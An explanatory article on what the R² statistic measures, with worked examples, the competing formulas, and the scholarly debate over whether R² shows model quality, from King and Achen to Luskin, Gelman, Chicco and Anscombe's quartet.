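# What R² measures and why researchers distrust it

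## What R² is and how it is calculated

R² (read "R squared"), or the coefficient of determination, compares a model's prediction errors with the errors from simply predicting the average for every case. It is 1 if the model gets every case exactly right, and 0 if the model's squared errors add up to the same total as those from predicting the average. Researchers in fields from psychology to machine learning report R² when they predict something on a numerical scale. They usually turn it into a percentage, saying that a model with an R² of 0.6 "explains 60% of the variance".

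Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean. Squaring keeps distances above and below the mean from cancelling out. It also gives large distances far more weight than small ones, so a case 4 units from the mean adds sixteen times as much as a case 1 unit away. R. A. Fisher introduced the word in this sense in 1918 (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018, *A century of variance*).

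Variance can also be read as a prediction error, and R² rests on that reading. Suppose someone has to predict an outcome, Y, such as a stranger's weight, and knows nothing about the stranger. If squared error is the penalty, the best single guess is the mean. Any other guess has an average squared error equal to the variance plus the squared distance between that guess and the mean. So the variance of Y is the average squared error of the best prediction that uses no information about the individual case. This prediction is the baseline. A predictor, X, such as the stranger's height, is useful to the extent that it brings the errors below the baseline's, and R² expresses the improvement as a fraction:

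R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the baseline's squared errors)

### A worked example

Take five cases in which x is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and y is 2, 4, 5, 4 and 5. The mean of y is 4, so the baseline prediction is 4 for every case. The model is a straight line. Least squares, the usual way to fit one, picks the slope and intercept that minimize the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the observed outcome minus the model's prediction.

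To get the slope, we multiply each x's distance from the mean of x by the matching y's distance from the mean of y and add up the products, which gives 6. We then divide by the sum of the squared x distances, which is 10, so the slope is 0.6. A least-squares line always passes through the point where x and y both equal their means, here x = 3 and y = 4, so the intercept is 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The line is y = 2.2 + 0.6x.

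| x | y | y minus mean | Squared | Prediction | Residual | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 6 | | | 2.4 |

The baseline's squared errors total 6 and the line's total 2.4, so R² = 1 − 2.4/6 = 0.6. This means the line reduces the total squared error by 60%, but R² doesn't show how the reduction is spread across cases. Most of it comes from the first case, where the squared error falls from 4 to 0.64. The line does worse than the baseline in the second and fourth cases, because the mean exactly matches the observed values there.

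Dividing the line's 2.4 by the number of cases gives the mean squared error (MSE), 0.48. Dividing the baseline's 6 by the same number gives the variance of y, 1.2, so the ratio between the two is unchanged. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, write R² in this form and point out that the variance is fixed for a given set of outcomes, so ranking models from highest to lowest R² always gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest MSE.

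The square root of the MSE is the RMSE, which is about 0.69 here. The RMSE has the same units as the outcome, so if y were a weight in kilograms, the RMSE would be about 0.69 kg. R² has no units because calculating it involves dividing one quantity in squared kilograms by another, which cancels the units.

Both the MSE and the RMSE somewhat understate the error. Least squares fits the line to these five points, so the line lies closer to them than the true relationship would. The standard error of the regression corrects for this by dividing the sum of squared residuals by the number of cases minus the number of fitted coefficients, then taking the square root. With five cases, one slope and one intercept, the divisor is 3, and the standard error is the square root of 2.4/3, or about 0.89.

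Adjusted R² carries the same correction over to R². Carnegie Mellon University's *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (2015), a set of lecture notes for a regression course, gives the reason for it: the plain average of the squared residuals is slightly too low as an estimate of the true noise. The standard version corrects the baseline as well, since the mean is also an estimate from the data. For n cases and p predictors,

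adjusted R² = 1 − [squared residuals / (n − p − 1)] / [total squares / (n − 1)]

In the example, adjusted R² is 1 − (2.4/3)/(6/4), or about 0.47. The drop from 0.60 is large only because the example has just five cases. With 500 cases and the same R², the adjusted value would be 0.599.

The adjustment matters most when a model has many terms. Adding a term to a least-squares model can never lower its in-sample R², which is computed on the data used to fit the model, because the fitting procedure can always give the new term a coefficient of zero. Adding x² to the line above raises R² to 0.79, and adding x³ as well raises it to 0.94. With x⁴ too, the curve passes through all five points and R² is exactly 1, as it would be for any five outcomes. Adjusted R² is 0.58 for the curve with x² and 0.76 for the curve with x³, but it is undefined for the curve with x⁴ because n − p − 1 is zero. The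 adjustment therefore reduces the gain from extra terms without cancelling it, and it does not replace testing the model on new data.

### Three formulas, and where they part

Textbooks and software also often calculate R² by dividing the variance of the predictions by the variance of the outcomes, or by squaring the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. For a least-squares line with an intercept, both methods give the same answer as one minus the ratio of squared errors.

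The example shows why. The predictions lie −1.2, −0.6, 0, 0.6 and 1.2 from the mean of 4, and the squares of these distances add up to 3.6. That is exactly the amount by which 2.4 falls short of 6. Each outcome's distance from the mean is the prediction's distance plus the residual, so the total of squares is

6 = 3.6 + 2.4 + 2 × (sum of each prediction's distance times its residual)

and the last sum is zero. It has to be zero after least squares. If the residuals still tended to rise or fall with the predictions, tilting the line a little would reduce the squared error, and the line would not have been the best one. Hence 3.6/6 and 1 − 2.4/6 are the same number. The correlation comes from the same quantities: it is 6 divided by the square root of 10 × 6, about 0.775, and its square is 36/60, or 0.6 again.

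A correlation is the same in both directions, so predicting x from y gives the same R² as predicting y from x, as the Carnegie Mellon University notes point out. With the five points, the best line for predicting x is y − 1. Its squared residuals add up to 4, against a total of 10 for x, so R² is 0.6. The notes also derive a formula in which R² is the squared slope times the variance of x, divided by the variance of y. The value therefore depends partly on how widely the predictor is spread.

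All of this holds for least squares with an intercept. If the predictions come from another source, such as a rule of thumb, a model fitted to other data, or a line forced through a particular point, the residuals may be correlated with the predictions. The formulas can then give different values. The table compares the fitted line with two other rules for the same five outcomes.

| Prediction rule | One minus error ratio | Variance ratio | Squared correlation |
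|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 + 0.6x | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2x | −6 | 6.67 | 0.6 |
| 5.8 − 0.6x | −1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The rule 2x is exact for the first two cases and then overshoots, predicting 10 where the outcome is 5. Its squared errors add up to 42, seven times the baseline's, so R² is −6. A negative R² means that predicting the mean every time would have been more accurate. The squared correlation stays at 0.6 because 2x is still a linear function of x. The rule 5.8 − 0.6x slopes the wrong way, predicting low values where outcomes are high, but its squared correlation is also 0.6 because squaring removes the minus sign.

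Such cases occur in ordinary software. kvr2's *Pitfalls of R2*, the guide to a teaching package for the statistical language R, works through ten points in which y falls from 180 to about 145 as x rises from 110 to 200. A line forced through the origin must slope upwards to come near these points, so it rises while the data fall. For this line, one minus the error ratio is −8.2 and the squared correlation is 0.90. A version of the variance ratio that measures the predictions from the mean of the outcomes gives 4.39, which cannot be a share of anything because it exceeds 1. For lines without an intercept, R's own summary compares the model with predicting zero every time, which gives 0.93 here.

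The package takes its formulas from a 1985 paper by the statistician Tarald Kvålseth, who sorted eight existing definitions of R² and added a ninth. According to kvr2, Kvålseth recommended one minus the error ratio because it can never exceed 1 and can always be read as a reduction in error. Christensen (2007), in *General Prediction Theory and the Role of R2*, prefers the squared correlation for models other than ordinary linear ones. He grants that a bad predictor can have a high squared correlation, and says the measure shows only a model's potential to predict. To achieve that potential, one has to fit a second line from the predictions to the outcomes and use its output instead. For the rule 2x, the second line is 2.2 plus 0.3 times the prediction, which is the original least-squares line again, with its R² of 0.6.

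The choice between the two measures therefore depends on whether anyone will make the correction. If people will use the predictions as they stand, the size of the errors matters, and only one minus the error ratio reflects it. That is the reason to treat that formula as the definition of R² and the other two as shortcuts that are valid after least squares.

### What X could explain and what one model explains

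The calculations so far concern a particular sample and a particular line. People who say that "height explains a third of the variance in weight" usually mean something more general, a fact about height and weight in a whole population. Leon Lang, in *X explains Z% of the variance in Y*, sets out a definition for this. Take all the people of one height and find the variance of their weights. Do the same for every other height, and average the results, giving common heights more weight than rare ones. This average is the variance that remains once height is known. Then

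population R² = 1 − (average remaining variance of Y once X is known) / (total variance of Y)

The averaging is necessary because the remaining spread may differ from one height to another. For example, half of a population might be short and weigh 50 or 70 kg, equally often, while the other half is tall and weighs 70 or 110 kg, equally often. The variance is 100 within the short group and 400 within the tall group, so the average remaining variance is 250. The total variance is 475. Knowing whether someone is short or tall therefore accounts for 1 − 250/475, or about 47%, of the variance in weight across the whole population.

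This definition does not involve a line or curve. X does not even have to be a number, and Lang mentions a person's entire genetic information as a possible X. A model becomes necessary when the data are limited. In a real sample, nearly every measured height may occur only once, so most groups contain one person, whose weight is the group's mean. The remaining variance is then zero or close to it, and the share explained is 100% or close to it. This would also happen with the five points above, where each value of x appears once. To avoid it, researchers assume that the average of Y changes with X in some regular way, fit a line or curve to represent the change, and measure the squared error left around it.

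The result then depends on the line or curve as well as on X. Lang illustrates this with cubes of water, where X is the length of a side and Y is a slightly noisy measurement of the volume. A model that cubes the side length explains almost all of the variance, the best straight line explains a good part of it, and a badly chosen straight line can have a negative R². R² still depends on the model when the volumes are exact and X determines them completely. For sides of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm, the volumes are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 cubic centimetres. The cubic rule has an R² of 1. The best straight line, −46.2 + 30.4 times the side, has an R² of 0.89, although it assigns the smallest cube a volume of about −16. A line that slopes downwards, 100 minus 20 times the side, has an R² of −1.57.

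Christensen gives the general result behind the example. The predictor of Y with the smallest average squared error is the average of Y among all cases with the same X. Any other predictor's average squared error equals that minimum plus the average squared distance between the two predictors, so what a model leaves unexplained has two parts: variation that no model could predict from X, and the model's failure to follow the average. The missing 0.11 in the cube example comes entirely from the second part. A model's R² in the population is therefore a lower limit on what X could explain. A low value may mean that X carries little information about Y or that the model has the wrong shape, and R² alone is not enough to tell which.

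More data of the same kind will not separate them either. As a sample grows, the R² of a fitted straight line settles on the share of the variation that the best straight line explains. The Carnegie Mellon University notes show that this happens even when the true relationship is not straight. With thousands of cubes between 1 and 5 cm, R² would still fall short of 1.

Researchers can occasionally estimate how much X explains without a model and without measuring X. Lang's example uses a study of identical twins who grew up apart to estimate how much of the variance in IQ scores genes account for. Because the twins in a pair share their genes, the variance within pairs serves as the variance that remains once genes are known. For a pair who score 100 and 110, the estimate is half the squared difference, or 50. Lang averages these estimates over 32 pairs, compares the average with the total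 variance, and arrives at about 79%. The calculation assumes that twins resemble the general population genetically, and that their environments are related to their genes in the same way as other people's. Thirty-two pairs are also a small sample. The figure estimates how much genes explain in total, not how well a particular formula predicts IQ from them, so it can be far higher than the R² of any existing genetic prediction.

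### The origin of the name

The word "determination" comes from the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who wanted to measure causes. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) describes a 1920 paper in which Wright asked how far heredity and the environment were responsible for the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Correlations between relatives could not settle this alone, because a correlation combines every route by which two things are connected. So Wright used what biologists already knew about inheritance to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and gave each arrow a number, the path coefficient, for the strength of that cause. He wrote that the squares of these numbers measure the "degree of determination by each cause", and for independent causes they add up to 1. In a randomly mated stock, he attributed 42.2% of the variation in coat pattern to heredity and 57.5% to irregularities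 of development, which left very little for the environment that littermates shared.

Wright set out the method in general form in 1921, in the paper that later writers usually cite for the coefficient of determination. When a single cause has a linear effect, the squared path coefficient equals the squared correlation, which is R². Wright's percentages depended on causal assumptions drawn from biology, but R² can be calculated from any two columns of numbers without such assumptions.

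## The case for R² as a summary of fit

The usual defence of R² relies only on arithmetic, whereas Wright's percentages depended on a causal diagram. Because R² has no units and its maximum is always 1, a reader can interpret an R² of 0.8 without knowing the scale of the outcome. An RMSE of 0.8 could come from an excellent model or a useless one, depending on that scale.

### What R² adds to the standard error

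In the graduate course reader *Linear Regression Analysis*, Weber (2026) predicts the popularity of about 4,400 Spotify tracks, scored from 0 to 100, using the artist's number of followers, the track's position on the album and whether the track has explicit content. The standard error of the regression is 22.7 points. This figure alone doesn't show whether the predictors helped, because that depends on how much the scores vary. The R² of 0.07 shows that they barely helped. Together the two figures imply that the scores have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 23.5 points, so the three predictors reduce the typical error by less than one point.

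Other figures from the same regression look far more impressive. Each predictor's coefficient is roughly 4 to 16 times its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary from sample to sample. The F-test, which checks whether all these coefficients could be zero, gives a value of 108.8, and chance would almost never produce a value that high. But for n cases and p predictors,

F = (R² / p) / [(1 − R²) / (n − p − 1)]

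so F combines R² with the number of cases. If the same R² had come from 50 tracks, F would have been about 1.15, which chance produces often.

The political scientist Gary King, one of the best-known critics of R², called it a poor substitute for test statistics in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (King, 1986) and told researchers to look at coefficients, standard errors and F-tests instead. The Spotify regression shows that test statistics are no better at replacing R². King's advice suits someone who wants to know how popularity differs between explicit and other tracks (about 4.7 points, with the other predictors held constant). But someone who wants to predict how popular a particular track will be also needs to know that the model predicts hardly better than the mean does.

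Christopher Achen, another political scientist, wrote in 1982 that R² "measures nothing of serious importance" and proposed reporting the standard error of the regression instead. Lewis-Beck and Skalaban (1991), in *The R-Squared*, quoted this and similar warnings at the start of their reply to the critics, and said R² had gone out of fashion in political science. The standard error of the regression is better for judging how far off a prediction is likely to be, in the units of the outcome. But it can't show how much the predictors helped, because that also depends on how large the errors would be without them.

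In *Stochastic Variation*, King (1991) disagreed with Lewis-Beck and Skalaban on some points but credited them with raising a question that methodologists had neglected, the role of systematic and stochastic variation in statistical models. Systematic variation is the part of the outcome that changes with the predictors, and stochastic variation is the random part. A low R² means that much remains to be found if the unexplained variation comes from causes that nobody has measured yet, but if that variation is truly random, even a complete theory of the subject would have a low R².

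The critics also saw some uses for R². In a 1986 article better known for its list of misuses, King accepted that R² measures the proportional reduction in error from a model with no predictors, though he doubted that this added meaning to political analyses. He called a high R² "generally good news" because it often comes with small standard errors and narrow confidence intervals, and said R² can help readers when a study omits more exact statistics. According to a passage quoted in *Fun with R2*, a Harvard University blog post, Achen thought R² could describe the shape of a cloud of points.

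Robert Luskin's defence of R², also from 1991, is titled *Abusus Non Tollit Usum*, Latin for "misuse does not rule out use". Richard Anderson-Sprecher gave a similar explanation for the hostility in 1994, arguing that so many people use R² that some are bound to misuse it. *What is R2 all about?*, by Figueiredo Filho, Silva and Rocha, quotes him but sides with King.

### Comparison with other measures of error

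Chicco and colleagues make a much broader claim than the political scientists did, recommending R² as the standard measure for evaluating regressions in every scientific field. They compare it with the MSE, the RMSE and three other measures. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) first divides each error by the true value. The symmetric version, SMAPE, divides instead by the average size of the true and predicted values, and runs from 0% to 200%.

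They rule out the MSE, RMSE, MAE and MAPE before testing, because these measures have no upper limit and a single value is therefore hard to judge. Their five constructed examples compare R² only with the remaining measure, SMAPE, rescaled so that 1 is the best value and 0 the worst. The table shows cases from four of the examples.

| True values | Predictions | R² | Rescaled SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
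| 1 to 100 | Exact, but 0 for every fifth value (1, 6, 11 and so on) | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 1 to 100 | Exact, but 0 for 1 to 10 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 100 | Exact, but 0 for 51 to 60 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 100 | Exact, but 0 for 91 to 100 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1 every time | −0.35 | 0.88 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 2 | 0 | 0.89 |

SMAPE gives a prediction of 0 the maximum penalty whether the true value is 5 or 95, so in the first four rows it depends only on the number of misses. R² also depends on their size, which is why Chicco and colleagues prefer it. In the remaining example, a straight line and a complicated curve predict 20 points that lie close to a line. The curve passes exactly through the first ten points and then veers away. Over all 20 points, the line has an R² of 0.96 and the curve has one of about −46 billion, while the curve's rescaled SMAPE is still 0.5.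 But over the first ten points alone, the curve has an R² of 1 and the line has one of 0.92.

These examples support R² only for people who think large errors deserve a much heavier penalty than small ones. In the fifth row the model always predicts 1, which is the median of the true values. Under absolute error, no constant prediction does better, and the mean does worse. R² is negative because it uses squared errors, for which the mean is the best constant. Chicco and colleagues also suggest that a positive R² is similar to a percentage of correctness, but in their first example 80 of the 100 predictions are exactly right and R² is 0.24. In the fourth row 90 are exactly right, and R² is below zero.

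They then test all six measures on the medical records of 615 people, some of whom have hepatitis C. They predict each person's diagnosis, coded as a number, using linear regression, a decision tree, and a random forest, which averages many trees. They train each method on a random 80% of the records, use it to predict the other 20%, and average the results over 100 repetitions.

| Method | R² | MSE | MAE | MAPE | SMAPE |
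|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.756 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.092 | 1.808 |
| Linear regression | 0.535 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 0.197 | 1.840 |
| Decision tree | 0.423 | 0.311 | 0.157 | 0.080 | 0.073 |

R², MSE and RMSE rank the random forest first and the decision tree last. MAE ranks the forest first and the tree second, while MAPE and SMAPE rank the tree first. Chicco and colleagues argue that the R² ranking is the most informative, partly because three of the six measures agree on it. But R², MSE and RMSE always give the same ranking when the models are tested on the same outcomes, so their agreement adds no evidence for it.

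The SMAPE values here are also a weak test. A SMAPE close to its maximum of 2 is hard to reconcile with a MAPE of 0.09, unless many true values are zero and the MAPE excludes them. When the true value is zero, any nonzero prediction gets the maximum SMAPE penalty, however close it is. Healthy people make up 88% of the sample, so if they were coded as 0, this would explain most of the result.

A second dataset supports R² better. It has 2,111 records, some of them synthetic, and the outcome is a person's level of obesity. R² is 0.87 for the random forest, 0.43 for the tree and 0.25 for linear regression. MAE and MAPE don't have to agree with R², but they rank the three models in the same order. Only SMAPE differs, ranking linear regression above the tree.

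Since R² and MSE always rank models identically on one dataset, R² can be more informative only when someone reads a single value on its own or compares results from different datasets. As an example of the second use, Chicco and colleagues imagine two studies that measure depression, one on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other from 0 to 10. They say that R² allows a direct comparison but RMSE does not.

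R² doesn't depend on the units of the scores, but it does depend on how much the people in each study differ. Suppose the models in two depression studies have RMSEs of 5 and 0.5, which is 5% of the scale in both studies. If the standard deviations of the scores are 10 and 1, R² is 0.75 in both. If the second study recruited only severely depressed people and its standard deviation is 0.6, R² falls to 0.31, although the errors are no larger. Dividing each RMSE by the length of its scale would show that the relative errors are equal.

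### Whether R² estimates anything

Researchers usually calculate a statistic from a sample to estimate a parameter, a fixed quantity in the population. For example, the average height of 1,000 randomly chosen adults in a country estimates the average height of all adults there. King argued in 1986 that R² has no relevant population parameter, so each value describes only the sample it comes from.

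One of King's examples starts with three points, (2, 5), (4, 5) and (4, 6). The least-squares line is y = 4.5 + 0.25x and the correlation is 0.5, so R² is 0.25. King then adds a fourth point, (20, 9.5), which lies exactly on the line. The line and the sum of squared residuals stay the same, but the correlation nearly doubles and R² rises to 0.96. King also cites a pair of plots by Achen in which the points fit the line equally well but R² is 0.2 in one and 0.5 in the other, because x is more spread out in the second.

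A quantity can depend on the spread of x, however, and still have a definite value in a population. Luskin's answer to King was that R² converges to a population parameter, meaning that it settles on a fixed value as the sample grows. For a straight-line relationship with slope b, where v is the variance of X in the population and s is the variance of the outcome around the line, that value is

population R² = b²v / (b²v + s)

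If the slope is 0.25 and s is 0.25, R² converges to 0.5 in a population where v is 4, and to 0.94 in one where v is 64. A large random sample gives an R² close to the population value because X has about the same spread in the sample as in the population. King's fourth point has such a large effect because it is far from the other three and makes up a quarter of the sample.

Luskin's argument depends on random sampling. In an experiment where researchers choose the values of X, such as the doses of a drug, v reflects their choices, and there may be no population in which the doses have that spread. King's objection therefore holds for such experiments.

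A population correlation exists whenever X and Y both have finite variances above zero, whatever the shape of their distributions. King's further reason for his view was that a sample correlation estimates a population correlation only if X and Y jointly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. This condition is too strict, since it excludes any predictor with just two values, such as agree or disagree. The population of short and tall people in the previous section had such a predictor, and its population R² was 0.47.

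King replied to Luskin in *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference*, where he called R² the "most widely used and abused" of the statistics in dispute. He argued that Luskin's argument about convergence depends on having the right predictors. If researchers don't know which predictors belong in the model, they can't assume that their R² is approaching the value for the true model, since a different set of predictors would usually lead to a different limit.

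But R² can approach a limit as the sample grows even when the model is wrong, as the Carnegie Mellon University notes show. For exact volumes of cubes with sides spread evenly between 1 and 5 cm, the R² of the best straight line approaches about 0.91. For sides between 1 and 2 cm it approaches 0.97, because the curve is closer to a straight line over the shorter range. The rule that connects sides to volumes is exact and the same in both cases, so neither number is a property of that rule.

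R² from a random sample therefore estimates the share of squared error that the best model of a given form, with given predictors, would remove in the population sampled. King was wrong if he meant that no such quantity exists, but his word was "relevant", and political scientists usually want to know how much the outcome changes with a predictor, which the slope measures. The population R² is relevant to someone who will use the predictions in that population.

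### Common ground between Gelman and King

In 2007 the statistician Andrew Gelman published an email exchange with King titled *R-squared*. King said he would not object to R² if it were used only to summarize data. He objected to people treating it as a measure of a model's success or correctness, and Gelman agreed.

Gelman used "data summary" to mean something that depends on how the researchers collected the data. In a study of drug doses and responses, a wider range of doses raises R² without changing the dose-response curve. Gelman doesn't count the doses as part of the model, so for him R² shows how informative a dataset is about a model. King replied that spreading out the doses does change the model. Both accepted that R² can rise when the relationship of interest has not changed.

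In *Using trends in R-squared to measure progress in criminology??* (2013), Gelman also called R² a useful summary of a fitted model. But he doubted that criminology's progress would show up as a rise in explained variance, because he did not typically measure progress in his own applied research by pure prediction.

In the *R-squared* exchange, King also accepted comparing R² between models with the same outcome, and wondered whether this was the only valid comparison. Gelman was less interested in this use and said he would compare models directly. In an example from Figueiredo Filho and colleagues, adding a second predictor to a model of the same 11 outcomes raises R² from 0.67 to 0.81 and lowers the standard error of the regression from 1.24 to 0.99. They conclude only that the second model fits better.

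Models compared by R² must have the same outcome because R² measures improvement over a baseline, which changes with the outcome. Figueiredo Filho and colleagues test a warning from King about this with data on mink and muskrat populations from 1850 to 1911. One model predicts this year's value from last year's value and another predictor. The second subtracts last year's contribution from the outcome and predicts what is left from the other predictor alone. That predictor's coefficient is almost the same in both models, 0.016 and 0.017, but R² is 0.45 in the first and 0.13 in the second. The first R² is higher because it includes the variation explained by last year's value, which the second model has already removed from the outcome.

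The cases have to be the same too. Statistical software often drops any case with a missing value, so two models of one outcome may cover different cases. If the first of the five cases in the previous section drops out, the best line for the other four has an R² of 0.2, compared with 0.6 for all five, even though its MSE is lower, at 0.20 instead of 0.48. R² falls because the dropped case supplied most of the variance, so the baseline's errors shrink even more than the line's.

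## The case that R² does not show whether a model is good

Dropping one of the five cases lowered R² from 0.6 to 0.2, even though the line's errors shrank. Christopher Achen's 1982 book explains in general terms why this can happen. In a passage quoted in *Fun with R2*, Achen calls R² a "Mulligan Stew" because it mixes the strength of the predictor's effect, the closeness of the points to the line and the variance of the predictor. King developed the criticism in 1986, as did the statistician Cosma Shalizi in his 2015 Carnegie Mellon University notes. Between them, they argue that a correct model can have a low R², a wrong model can have a high one, and researchers can raise R² without learning anything.

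### Correct models with a low R²

Suppose an outcome really does follow a straight line plus random noise:

Y = a + bX + noise

Let v be the variance of X and s the variance of the noise, and suppose the noise is unrelated to X. The constant a shifts every outcome by the same amount, so it has no effect on the spread. Multiplying X by b multiplies each distance from the mean by b and each squared distance by b², so the variance of a + bX is b²v. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, which makes the total variance of Y equal to b²v + s. Someone who knows X and the line can predict everything except the noise, so the variance that remains is s. The definition of population R² then gives the formula behind Luskin's reply to King:

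R² = 1 − s / (b²v + s) = b²v / (b²v + s)

The table shows what happens when b and s are both 1 and only the spread of the predictor changes.

| Variance of X | Variance of Y | R² | Baseline's RMSE | Line's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 3.16 | 1 |

The line is exactly right in every row, and its errors are always the same size. R² rises because the baseline gets worse. More noise lowers R². With v at 1 and s at 10, it is 0.09 again, even though the line is still correct.

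In *Is R-squared Useless?* (University of Virginia Library, 2015), Clay Ford uses simulated data to show that R² can change when the prediction error doesn't. He generates 100 outcomes from the line 2 + 1.2x plus noise. When x runs from 1 to 10, R² is 0.94. When x runs from 1 to 2 with the same noise, R² is 0.15, but the MSE is 0.647 both times. Ford concludes that the model predicts equally well in both datasets. The errors are the same size, but in the second dataset, predicting the mean every time would have given an RMSE of 0.87, against 0.80 for the line, so the low R² correctly reflects how little x improves the predictions there.

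In real data, a line can fit the averages well and still have a low R². The course text *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) predicts the weight of 15,494 women from their height and gets an R² of 0.17. Yet the average weights of women in different height groups all lie within 1.4 kg of the line. The estimated slope is 0.737 kg per centimetre, with a 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples) of 0.709 to 0.764.

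R² is low because women of the same height differ widely in weight. For a height of 160 cm, the 95% interval for the average weight is 58.5 to 58.9 kg, while the interval for a single woman's weight is 37 to 80 kg. A larger sample narrows the first interval but barely changes the second. Across thousands of random samples drawn from these women, the estimated slopes have a standard deviation of 0.25 in samples of 50 and 0.056 in samples of 1,000. As the sample grows, R² settles on the population value of 0.17 instead of improving.

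### Comparing R² across datasets

The formula also explains why R² is 0.2 in one of the two plots by Achen that King cites and 0.5 in the other. It can be rearranged as R²/(1 − R²) = b²v/s, which is 0.25 for the first plot and 1 for the second. If the slope and the noise are the same in both plots, a variance of X four times as large in the second is enough to produce the difference.

A model with a weaker effect can even have a higher R². The table uses numbers from *Computing R2/Evils of R2* (Williams, 2015), a handout for sociology students.

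| Population | Slope | Variance of X | Noise variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 27 | 0.57 |
| B | 2 | 16 | 27 | 0.70 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 27 | 0.57 |

The effect in B is two-thirds as large as in A, but B has a higher R². A and C have different slopes but the same R². Williams imagines a study in which an extra year of education raises men's income less than women's, but men vary more in how much education they have. R² could then be higher for men, and a careless reader would conclude that education matters more to men's income. Explaining why two values of R² differ requires comparing the slopes, the spread of the predictors and the noise separately.

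*The R-Squared* quotes a 1977 textbook in which Eric Hanushek and John Jackson urged extreme caution in comparing R² between models estimated on different data. Shalizi calls it pointless to collect published R² values to see whether ecologists or criminologists have become better at explaining things. The average could rise simply because researchers had begun to study more varied samples.

### Wrong models with a high R²

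Shalizi's example of a wrong model is a straight line fitted to a curve. His simulation draws 200 values of x, most of them small and a few much larger, and calculates each outcome as (x − 1)² times a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. The outcomes fall until x reaches 1 and then rise more and more steeply. The straight line still has an R² of 0.745.

In a very large sample from the same simulation, the best straight line would be −7 + 6x, with an R² of about 0.68. It predicts a negative outcome for the 44% of cases where x is below about 1.17, although the outcome can never be negative. R² is still high because most of the squared error from predicting the mean comes from the few cases with a large x, which have enormous outcomes, and the line comes much closer to those outcomes than the mean does. The true curve would have an R² of about 0.985.

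A significance test does not reveal the problem either. Shalizi repeated the simulation 10,000 times and ran an F-test on each line. The largest p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the true slope were zero, was around 10⁻³⁵. The p-values are this small because a sloping line fits the data far better than a flat one, but the test does not check whether the relationship is straight.

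A model with the wrong shape can have an R² as close to 1 as anyone likes. The best straight line for the volumes of cubes has an R² of 0.97 for sides between 1 and 2 cm, and narrowing the range to between 1 and 1.1 cm raises it above 0.999. Shalizi says that a large enough variance of X will also bring R² arbitrarily close to 1 in such cases, provided that the best line has a slope, but this is too strong. Stretching out the values of x in the simulation also increases the line's misfit, and in large samples R² approaches only about 0.79.

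The best-known demonstration dates from 1973, when the statistician Francis Anscombe published four invented datasets to counter the belief that calculations are exact and graphs merely rough. *Simple Linear Regression*, a University of Waterloo handout by Cherry, reproduces them with small changes. Each dataset has 11 cases, a mean of 9 for x and 7.5 for y, a least-squares line of 3 + 0.5x, and an R² of about 0.67.

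| Dataset | What a plot shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered around a rising straight line |
| 2 | A smooth curve that rises, levels off and starts to fall |
| 3 | Ten points almost exactly on a line, and one far above it |
| 4 | Ten points at x = 8, and one at x = 19 |

The line is a reasonable model only for the first dataset. The second needs a curve. In the third, the outlier pulls the line upwards, and Cherry shows that leaving it out changes the slope from 0.5 to 0.35 and raises R² to 0.9996. In the fourth, the slope depends entirely on one point. Without it, x would not vary and the slope would be undefined.

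The standard error of the regression, which Achen preferred, doesn't distinguish these datasets either. It is 1.24 in all four, as regression output from Duke University illustrates. Adjusted R² is about 0.63 in each, and the standard error of the slope is 0.12. Anscombe's datasets are therefore a reason to plot the data, and they are as much an argument against every other single-number summary as against R².

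### Unrelated series

With data collected over time, R² can be high even when the predictor has nothing to do with the outcome. Granger and Newbold (1974) demonstrated this with random walks in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*. Each value in a random walk is the previous value plus a random step, so the series has no built-in direction. They generated pairs of independent walks, each 50 values long, and predicted one from the other. The usual test found a relationship in about three-quarters of 100 simulations, when it should have found one by mistake in only about 5.

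In a larger experiment, they used up to five unrelated predictors at once, with 100 simulations for each number of predictors. They then repeated the simulations using the changes from one value to the next.

| Unrelated predictors | False findings, levels | Average adjusted R², levels | False findings, changes | Average adjusted R², changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% | 0.004 |
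| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% | −0.007 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% | 0.006 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% | 0.012 |

Neighbouring values of a random walk are so similar that 50 of them hold much less information than 50 independent cases. Over a short period, many walks happen to drift mostly one way. The fitted line between two such walks slopes upwards if they drift in the same direction and downwards if they drift in opposite directions, and R² is well above zero in both cases. Regressing the changes in one walk on the changes in the other almost eliminates these false relationships, because the changes are independent random steps.

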